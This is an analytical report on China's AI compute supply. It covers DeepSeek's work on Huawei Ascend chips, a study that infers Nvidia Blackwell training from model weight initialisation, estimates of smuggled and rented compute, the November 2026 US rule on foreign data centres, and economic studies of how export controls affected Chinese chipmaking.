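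TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek raised the decode speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per chip, or about 2.75 times the original speed. Part of the gain came from spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32, which Huawei's large systems make possible. Improvements to the Ascend versions of DeepSeek's own tools also contributed, so customers' work on the software is already improving the chips' performance.

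Huawei is more optimistic. Its chip design arm, HiSilicon, says leading AI laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago, according to ServerNews, which relayed a report by The Register. HiSilicon has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent reports support part of its view. Reuters' sources, quoted by Wccftech, said Chinese technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely than earlier Ascends because it is more compatible with CUDA and responds faster. However, by making the chip more compatible with CUDA, Huawei also implicitly acknowledges how much existing software depends on it.

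The strongest counter-evidence is that Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI, which considers Huawei's CANN software years behind. The release of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 allowed a direct comparison. DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to tune its software, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei demonstrated support for the model on release day. SemiAnalysis found that the two main open-source inference engines also ran V4 well on Nvidia's chips from the start, even though Nvidia had no early access. The large community of CUDA programmers had already done much of the work.

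Shan and Patel, by contrast, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. The disagreement may arise because they are considering different users. DeepSeek has some of the best kernel programmers in the world and tunes the software for its own models. An ordinary company with a different model needs tools that work without such effort. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, relays the argument that publishing DeepSeek's code will save other companies much of the work of adapting to Ascend. The code should be most useful to companies whose models resemble DeepSeek's.

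The new tools also leave developers free to use chips other than Huawei's. TileLang still supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, and DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia and Huawei. The tools make it easier to move to Ascend, and equally easy to move back if Nvidia's chips become available again.

### Traces of banned chips in model weights

A Chinese company may praise Ascend in public and train on Nvidia's chips in private. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published a study that looks for evidence of this in the models themselves. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, describes the method in detail. It works only on models whose developers have published the weights, and it relies on how software fills a new model with random numbers before training:

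1. PyTorch produces the starting weights with a random-number generator called Philox. The generator begins from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequences.
2. The GPU divides this work among many parallel threads. Their number depends on how many processing units the chip has: 132 in Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100), 148 in the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 in the GB200 and GB300.
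3. The number of threads determines where each value lands. In DePue's simplified example with 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.
4. Training changes most weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text.
5. The researcher tries different seeds and thread layouts until one of them reproduces the surviving values.

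Separate research supports two premises of the method. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) documents that PyTorch uses Philox on GPUs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that models still carried a detectable trace of their starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens. Leading models train on far more text, and the trace in that study identified the seed, not the chip.

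DePue found layouts that match Blackwell in six models Chinese companies have released since April 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash match the GB200 or GB300. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper.

DePue then ran the recovered settings on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, the Russian site iXBT reports, and the B300 could not. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested from Kimi K3.

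Chance cannot plausibly explain these matches. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. In a search that large, the best match from luck alone should be about √(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7 standard deviations above the average, but the best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. "In every case, our method agrees with the public announcement", he wrote in his report, which Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* quotes.

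The one alternative he found is AMD's MI300X, which produces the same layouts if its operator switches off about half of its 304 processing units. He could rule this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia's and AMD's chips calculate certain values slightly differently. Of the 377 surviving values on which they differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five, since a developer would have to use the same odd setting on every chip that produced the starting weights. AMD is slightly less unlikely for Ant, which Bloomberg reported in March 2025 to be training models on AMD's chips as well as Chinese ones. Exporting the MI300X to China also requires an American licence.

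The study is strong evidence about which chips created the models' starting weights, but weaker evidence about which chips trained them. A developer could create the weights on a Blackwell and train the model on something else, although there is little obvious reason to do so. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, DePue's report claims only that the match "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwells also trained the models. The six models are also not six independent cases, because Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further.

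The weights also contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them, so they cannot show whether a model was trained on chips rented abroad or smuggled into China. NDTV Profit's *Skirting US Curbs* cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and running them in China on domestic chips. DePue published his study four days before the American rule on foreign data centres, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, no known law prohibited such renting at the time. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using Nvidia Blackwell chips that smugglers had removed from foreign data centres and shipped to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

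Outside checks remain incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have verified the results, but he does not name them. Soha says that two days after publication, the public files lacked data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

His estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less reliable than the matches. DePue's group is not confident in them because they depend on training data and running times that cannot be determined from the weights. He calculates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, assuming 35% utilisation, but his full range runs from 250 to 4,500. For larger models, he estimates 3,000 for V4-Pro and 4,500 for K3. Clusters of those sizes would cost between $200 million and $300 million, at about $70,000 per GPU.

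The results fit a division of labour in which Chinese developers train on Nvidia's chips and serve their models on Ascend. V4, which DeepSeek tuned for Ascend, shows signs of Blackwell. So does Ant's model, although Ant has also trained on Chinese chips. The newest models in the study from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper instead. The method cannot distinguish the banned H100 from the H800, which was legal for a time.

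DePue found no trace in V4.1 Flash, the model that DeepSeek now serves on Ascend. DeepSeek may have trained it on Huawei's chips, but it could equally have used different software, or training could have changed every starting weight. Developers can now easily hide their hardware, for example by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor.

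## Market and trade records: where China's computing power comes from

Traces in a model's weights can identify the chips a developer used, but not how it got them. Company accounts, licence records, court cases and trade reports help show where the chips came from. China's computing power has four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Only the first could keep growing if foreign supply were cut off completely, so its share is a fair measure of how far the world's compute has split.

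### Adding up the four sources

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has estimated all four sources for 2026. Its total is 4.6 million H100e, of which about 1 million are in foreign data centres, according to ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. Hindustan Times reports that nearly a quarter of the total is rented and another fifth is smuggled. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips must account for the rest.

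| Source in 2026 | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | about 1.0 million | 22% |
| Smuggled | about 0.9 million | 20% |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | about 2.7 million | 58% |
| All | 4.6 million | 100% |

Before the American rule on foreign data centres came out, IFP also forecast that the total would reach 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Rented chips would provide 2.8 million of that total and 1.8 million of the 4.2 million added. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American-designed, 2.9 million of this would be inside China, slightly less than the 3.1 million from Chinese and other designers.

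Other analysts put the rented share higher or lower. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates it at roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) puts it at about a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The rented clusters suit such training because they are much larger than most clusters in China.

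These figures differ mainly because the analysts divide by different totals. ChinaTalk puts the rented pool at about 1.2 million H100e, close to IFP's 1 million. If that is a fifth of all of China's computing power, the total is about 6 million H100e, and if it is a third of the frontier-usable portion, that portion is about 3.6 million. Wang's 30% would imply a total of 4 million for the same pool.

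ChinaTalk's estimates depend heavily on the model used. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip purchases, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access, and got about 2.8 million H100e, more than a third of it rented. By November the implied total had doubled. Most of the increase must come from the new model, because China cannot have added 3 million H100e in seven months when Huawei will make less than 1 million in the whole year. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute Chinese AI services need. This is weak confirmation of the April total, because its author describes the method as mostly guesswork and already knew that total, which a colleague had published the day before.

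Chinese officials publish a count of their own. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. An earlier official figure, 788 exaflops in June 2025, referred to 16-bit numbers, as Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, notes. If the new one does too, it converts as follows:

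2,592 million trillion ÷ 989 trillion per H100 ≈ 2.6 million H100e

That is close to IFP's 2.7 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, but the match may be a coincidence, because it is unclear whether the officials left out smuggled chips or counted older and weaker ones that IFP ignores. The growth is more informative. In 2025 IDC expected China to reach 2,782 exaflops in 2028, and by this count it has nearly reached that level two years early.

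#### The two sources nobody records

Smuggled and rented chips are the least certain parts of any estimate of China's computing power. A working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, announced by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI has since put the total smuggled through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000, which would have been about a third of China's compute at the time. It ran thousands of simulations using indictments and press investigations that show chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and signs of how many are on sale inside China. IFP's figure of 0.9 million for 2026 is well within Epoch AI's range.

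Cloud providers have contracts and invoices for the compute they rent to Chinese customers, but they do not publish the totals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore gives a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top of this range is twice IFP's figure for all of China's compute. Low estimates are based on the large sites that analysts can link to Chinese tenants, and they may miss smaller contracts with ordinary cloud companies. ChinaTalk finds that about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at such sites is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Between January and October 2026, tracked capacity at sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 0.7 million H100e.

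### The H200 dispute

Legal imports could have become a much larger source in 2026, but first Beijing and then Nvidia limited them.

In December 2025 the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, an arrangement that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated with President Trump. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch. The Commerce Department followed in January with a policy of case-by-case review. Congress was then considering limits on remote access, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the two developments sent mixed signals about Washington's aims. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* opposed the sales, arguing that they would add to China's supply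 of advanced compute and do little to slow its chip industry.

Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H200. The United States required the chips to stay in China, while Chinese officials told firms to buy Nvidia chips only for operations abroad, according to the newsletter AI Central. Buyers therefore could not satisfy both governments. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

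Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the line that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, which ended in late October, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. On 5 November Reuters reported that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong.

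These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, a tenth of the price of a B300. At $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000. Nvidia may have sold the others in a different quarter, or may not count a sale until the customer accepts delivery. Reuters' sources could also have overstated the stock.

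On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but did not explain why. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Huang, who had stepped down that month, returned as chief executive on 23 November, but The Straits Times expects his return to bring Chinese companies little relief.

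An H200 has the same processing power on paper as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong would be about 600,000 H100e. That is 13% of IFP's total for China and more than two thirds of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Beijing has so far preferred to reserve demand for domestic suppliers, but it could let the chips in at short notice to ease a shortage, as Hindustan Times points out.

### The November rule as a natural experiment

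The American rule on foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, looks like a good candidate for a natural experiment, in which an outside decision changes conditions for some people or firms at a known date and researchers can compare what happened before and after. The rule targeted a route that Chinese firms were using heavily. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays Financial Times reporting that the two firms had been shifting to rented chips in South-East Asia since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20. DeepSeek, which had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips, continued to train in China.

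But supply had already tightened before the rule. In early November Oracle backed out of a deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, after American officials raised objections, according to ChinaTalk. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia wanted its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Black-market prices for B300 systems had risen to $2.8 million. A simple comparison of October with December would therefore attribute to the rule some changes that began before it, and would also include the effects of Nvidia's decision to stop H200 shipments the day after the government announced the rule.

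#### The first weeks

The table lists the reactions up to early December. Statements to investors are weaker evidence than cancelled deliveries, because a company can blame the rule for delays it would have had anyway.

| Who | Reaction | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop | Earnings call, 18 November |
| Alibaba | It could scale back its long-term target for data centres | Its chief executive, 19 November |
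| Banks | They paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance | Reported action |
| Nvidia's server makers | At least two suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia | An analyst at Maybank |
| TSMC and Samsung | They began to pause shipments of chips to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi | Financial Times |
| Investors in Chinese chip suppliers | Some share prices rose by the daily limit of 20% | Stock market, 30 November |

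The Straits Times reported the first four reactions. ChinaTalk's report on TSMC and Samsung covers the November rule's stricter conditions for foundries and packagers. ChinaTalk expects most phone chips to get licences eventually but is unsure about data-centre chips.

The share prices reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) show that investors expect more orders for domestic chips. According to the Chinese broker Orient Securities, leading model developers have indicated they will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. Neither the share prices nor the broker's claim is evidence of more production.

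The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Kress replied that Nvidia's backlog of orders for its newest chips was large enough to prevent any effect on total revenue. If she is right, chips that would have gone to data centres with Chinese tenants will go to other customers. Jefferies' forecast looks high for Chinese demand alone. A B300 equals about 3.4 H100e by peak speed, so the 1.8 million H100e that IFP expected Chinese firms to add abroad in 2027 would be about 530,000 B300s, or $21 billion at $40,000 each. Jefferies may have included networking equipment and lost sales to other customers in the five countries that now need licences.

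#### Questions the first weeks cannot answer

Most of the existing rentals may still be running, since their operators have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year and has not said how it will judge them. One earlier case suggests it could be strict. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House of Representatives disclosure of 19 November, and BIS returned all the applications without action. The chips would have roughly doubled China's rented pool.

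The exemption for recommender systems could weaken the rule considerably. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites, and 69% of its revenue comes from a technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Recommending videos is ByteDance's main business, but the same chips can also train language models. BIS will have to decide how to check what customers do with them.

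The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent directly from American data centres, so it supported a bill that would give the government power over both kinds of rental. Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks middlemen could also lease capacity for Chinese firms in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

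ChinaTalk measures the rule's possible effect in months of compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese firms would reach a given amount of compute than they would without the rule. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, every 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. Stopping a fifth of the rentals would therefore delay Chinese firms by about two months, and stopping half would delay them by between five and six. The estimate covers only compute. Model quality also depends on algorithms and on how much Chinese developers learn by training on the outputs of American models.

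*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The gap was about six and a half months before the rule, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). Nobody can test the nine-month forecast yet, because developers trained the models they released in November and December on chips they already had.

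Comparing companies will be a better test. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best domestic ones. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax rent much of their compute and may now have to rent it from these larger rivals. If the rule has a strong effect, the start-ups' new models should be delayed more in 2027 than the big companies' models. But the start-ups also depend on new investment, so a longer delay could instead result from funding that falls short for reasons unrelated to chips.

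### Market shares

Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Wang. Huawei had a fifth, about twice its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities. Both figures fit UBS's estimate that domestic companies supplied 40% of the market that year, which would leave about 5% for AMD and other foreign suppliers. Huawei claimed in February 2026 that Ascend had already overtaken Nvidia in sales, ServerNews reports. By the analysts' figures, that cannot be true of 2025, but it could be true of the first months of 2026, when Nvidia was selling almost nothing to China.

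Shares like these can refer to revenue, the number of chips or computing power, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a market consists of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs at $37,000 each and 100,000 B300s at $40,000 each.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $4.0 billion | 48% |
| H100e | 51,000 | 340,000 | 13% |

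Huawei has half of this market by units and almost half by revenue, but supplies about an eighth of the computing power. Real markets show the same pattern. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their computing power, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. The average chip sent to China was therefore at most about half as powerful as the average chip sent elsewhere. The United States received about 72% of the computing power over the whole period and 78% in the first half of 2026.

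How dominant Huawei looks among Chinese suppliers also depends on the measure. With a fifth of the market, it would have half of the 40% that domestic companies supplied in 2025. Epoch AI, which counts computing power, estimates Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%. Some of the difference may be because Huawei's smaller rivals sell weaker chips, which add a lot to unit counts but little to computing power.

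These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably miss most smuggled ones. UBS forecasts that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, but even a share near 100% would not mean that Chinese companies were independent of American technology. Alibaba or ByteDance could buy only Chinese chips for its data centres at home and still train its best models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

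### SMIC's accounts and Huawei's exports

SMIC's results are evidence of strong domestic demand but show little about AI accelerators. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, puts third-quarter revenue at a record $3.19 billion, up 6.1% from the previous quarter. Customers in China accounted for 90.8% of it, or about $2.9 billion. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the unexpectedly high revenue to demand for AI-related products, but the products he named were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Foundries make these chips on older processes, and a server needs many of them regardless of who designed its accelerators. SMIC can therefore profit from the AI boom without making more Ascend dies.

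The accounts do support the view that manufacturing capacity is scarce. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, according to Maybank's Benjamin Ho. Zhao said the industry expects a severe shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Computing chips may remain scarce after that, he said, even if AI memory supplies recover.

Global Times also cites China's exports of integrated circuits as a sign of technological progress. These exports rose 111% to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026. But this figure covers every kind of chip, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in their Chinese factories, and memory prices have been high all year. It does not show that China exports AI accelerators in large numbers.

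Huawei has sold few Ascends abroad. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had offered its older 910B to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in quantities of only a few thousand chips, and that it lacked the supply to export the newer 910C. A Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project with 3,000 Ascends that May, but the government distanced itself from the statement within a day. Huawei's supply has grown since then, but so has the queue of Chinese buyers. Large exports would make Chinese developers wait even longer while Beijing is asking them to give up Nvidia.

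### Two supply chains or one porous one

Trade records do not yet show a Chinese computing supply separate from the US-allied one. The clearest measure is Epoch AI's production model, in which about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Huawei is likely to make in 2026, or 43%, depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The other 500,000 equal about 11% of all the compute that IFP attributes to China, and SMIC still uses foreign machines to make them. The rest of China's supply includes Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Nvidia chips in China and older Huawei Ascend chips with TSMC dies.

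Chinese designers also use foreign factories. If TSMC and Samsung held back chips for ByteDance and Baidu in November, then some of the chips that market statistics count as domestic came from Taiwan or South Korea. SMIC, in turn, got 7.8% of its third-quarter revenue from American customers.

The separation is most advanced in purchases for data centres in China, where Washington and Beijing both now restrict American chips. Beijing's plans would take it further. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that in June 2026 Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres that would use 80% domestic chips. James thinks limited chip production could delay the 2028 target.

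Strict enforcement of the November rule would also make the two systems more separate, but it would not make China's supply mostly domestic. If Chinese firms lost every rented chip in IFP's 2026 estimate and replaced none, they would have 3.6 million H100e left, about a quarter of them smuggled.

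## Causal studies: whether the controls sped up or slowed down China's chip programme

Trade records show where China's chips come from, but not how many China would be making if the United States had never restricted sales. Any claim that the controls worked or failed depends on an assumption about what would have happened without them. Economists can estimate parts of this counterfactual, although most of their data come from before October 2022.

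### The two claims

In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said they had pushed Chinese companies, with government support, to develop their own chips faster. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, had similarly predicted that Chinese engineers would build the lithography machines they could not buy. Both men wanted to keep selling to China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, likewise claims that the controls "accelerated China's efforts" to build an independent AI industry, and that growing domestic sales now pay for more research. SMIC spent $258.4 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, about 8% of its revenue.

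The opposing claim is that China's leaders had already decided to build a chip industry and would have done so whatever the United States did. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that they have had many opportunities to change their overall goal and have refused every time. If so, the controls can only have slowed the programme down.

The backfire claim is that China makes more AI chips in a given year than it would have made without the controls, and the delay claim is that it makes fewer. Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese companies are spending more and working harder, so evidence of that does not settle the question. Even if the controls raised domestic production, China would not necessarily have more computing power overall than it would have had without them, because Chinese companies would also have bought far more Nvidia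 chips.

### Chinese chip policy before October 2022

Beijing set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in September 2014. It raised about 139 billion yuan, then more than $20 billion, and bought stakes in chipmakers including SMIC. In 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten technologies. American Affairs, a policy journal, says the plan aimed to replace foreign suppliers and set a target of 70% domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. Washington restricted few chip sales to China at the time, so neither programme was a response to controls like those of 2022.

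Patent data also suggest that China was becoming less dependent on foreign technology before the main controls. *Mapping US-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) combines patent data from both countries and finds that China's dependence on American technology rose in the 2000s and fell in the 2010s. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific ideas behind 6.7 million Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers published them. These papers measure dependence on ideas, however, and a country that needs fewer foreign ideas can still need foreign lithography machines.

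The United States then began to restrict individual companies. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, on its Entity List, and two days later the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua had stolen trade secrets from Micron. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua never became a significant DRAM producer. CXMT, founded the same year as Jinhua, kept its access to American tools in that period and grew into a major producer. The contrast fits the delay claim well, though it involves only two companies and Jinhua also lost its Taiwanese technology partner.

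Washington added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei's phone revenue halved within a year, according to Báo Mới's *Huawei xây dựng 'Nvidia của riêng Trung Quốc'*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Korean, Japanese and British newspapers. Huawei then became the largest customer for SMIC's 7 nm process, and its steady orders gave SMIC the production experience it needed to improve. Huawei also founded Hubble, an investment company that has reportedly backed more than 60 Chinese firms that make design software, materials, wafers and equipment.

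This is the best single case for the backfire claim. Until 2020, Huawei sent its best designs to TSMC and had little reason to help SMIC. But the same events set Huawei back. TSMC made Huawei's 2020 phone processor, the Kirin 9000, on a 5 nm process that is denser than the SMIC process Huawei used for the Kirin 9030 five years later.

The Huawei restrictions also make October 2022 a poor dividing line. SMIC went on the Entity List in December 2020, with a presumption of denial for items needed only for making chips at 10 nm or below. A simple comparison of the years before and after the 2022 rule would therefore treat nearly two years of restrictions on China's main foundry as normal trade.

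### Spending, procurement orders and imported machines

The Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan in its second round in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024, as much as in the first two rounds together. Equipment purchases are a better guide to what companies did with such money. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, publishes annual equipment sales by region.

| Year | Equipment sales in China | Main restrictions that year |
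|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.5 billion | United States lists Huawei |
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | Foundry ban for Huawei; United States lists SMIC |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | October rule on chips and equipment |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | Japanese and Dutch licensing; second American round |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | American controls on memory and more equipment |

Sales more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, before the October rule, and rose another 75% between 2022 and 2024. China's imports of chipmaking machines also recovered, rising 14% in 2023 to almost $40 billion, according to Chinese customs figures. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024.

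These numbers can support either side. They show a large increase in investment, probably partly because companies feared losing access and bought machines early. They also show that the controls still let China buy a lot of foreign equipment, most of it for older kinds of chip. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. Only a small part of that capacity can make AI processors. The regional totals also include Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.

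In September 2022, a month before the October rule, Beijing also ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, in a directive known as Document 79. The timing supports the view that Beijing would have pushed out foreign technology even without the controls. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and in December that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The equipment order is harder to imagine without American controls, because Chinese chipmakers had long preferred foreign machines.

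### What happened to restricted firms and their suppliers

Most of the quantitative studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms hit by a restriction with the change in similar firms that were not. If the restricted firms filed 10% more patents than before and the similar firms filed 22% more, the estimated effect of the restriction is a loss of about 10% (1.10 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 0.90), even though the restricted firms' patents rose. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the restriction.

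#### American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies that supplied Chinese firms on three US restriction lists. It compared them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

The suppliers cut ties well beyond what the law required. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones in China. They did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. In the 20 trading days after a listing, their share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of about $130 billion in market value across 156 suppliers. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment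 by 6.6%, but investment did not fall significantly.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that the listed Chinese firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already supplied the listed firms earned more revenue, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

The supply-chain data record which relationships exist but not the quality of the goods. If a Chinese firm replaces an American supplier of advanced machines with a Chinese supplier of weaker ones, the number of relationships stays the same. A listed firm may also stop disclosing its foreign suppliers. The data end in 2023 and the events studied are company listings, so the study cannot measure the effect of the October 2022 rule or the number of chips produced.

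bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) used a New York Fed staff report as proof that the controls were driving innovation in China's technology sector. But the staff report measured supplier relationships, and it cites the patent research of Han and colleagues for innovation.

Huang also argues that lost sales in China leave American companies with less money for research. There is little evidence for this. The fall in revenue did not bring a significant fall in investment, and a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. The economic cost may depend on how complete the restrictions are. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) estimates with a trade model that partly disrupting foreign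 chip production would lower American real income, while disrupting it comprehensively would raise it.

#### Chinese firms' patents and research

The clearest evidence of extra Chinese effort comes from an older US rule, which in 2007 began to require licences for certain civilian goods going to military users in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that imported the restricted goods with companies that imported goods the rule narrowly excluded. The affected companies imported much less of the restricted goods. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. They also filed more patents on unrelated subjects.

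This comparison is more convincing than most, because goods that only just escaped a rule should resemble the goods it covers. But it is a weaker guide to the chip controls. Only the United States imposed the 2007 rule, so importers could look for substitutes in Europe or Japan, whereas no country sells a substitute for ASML's EUV machines. Patents and research budgets also measure attempts, so the results do not show whether the companies managed to make what they could no longer buy.

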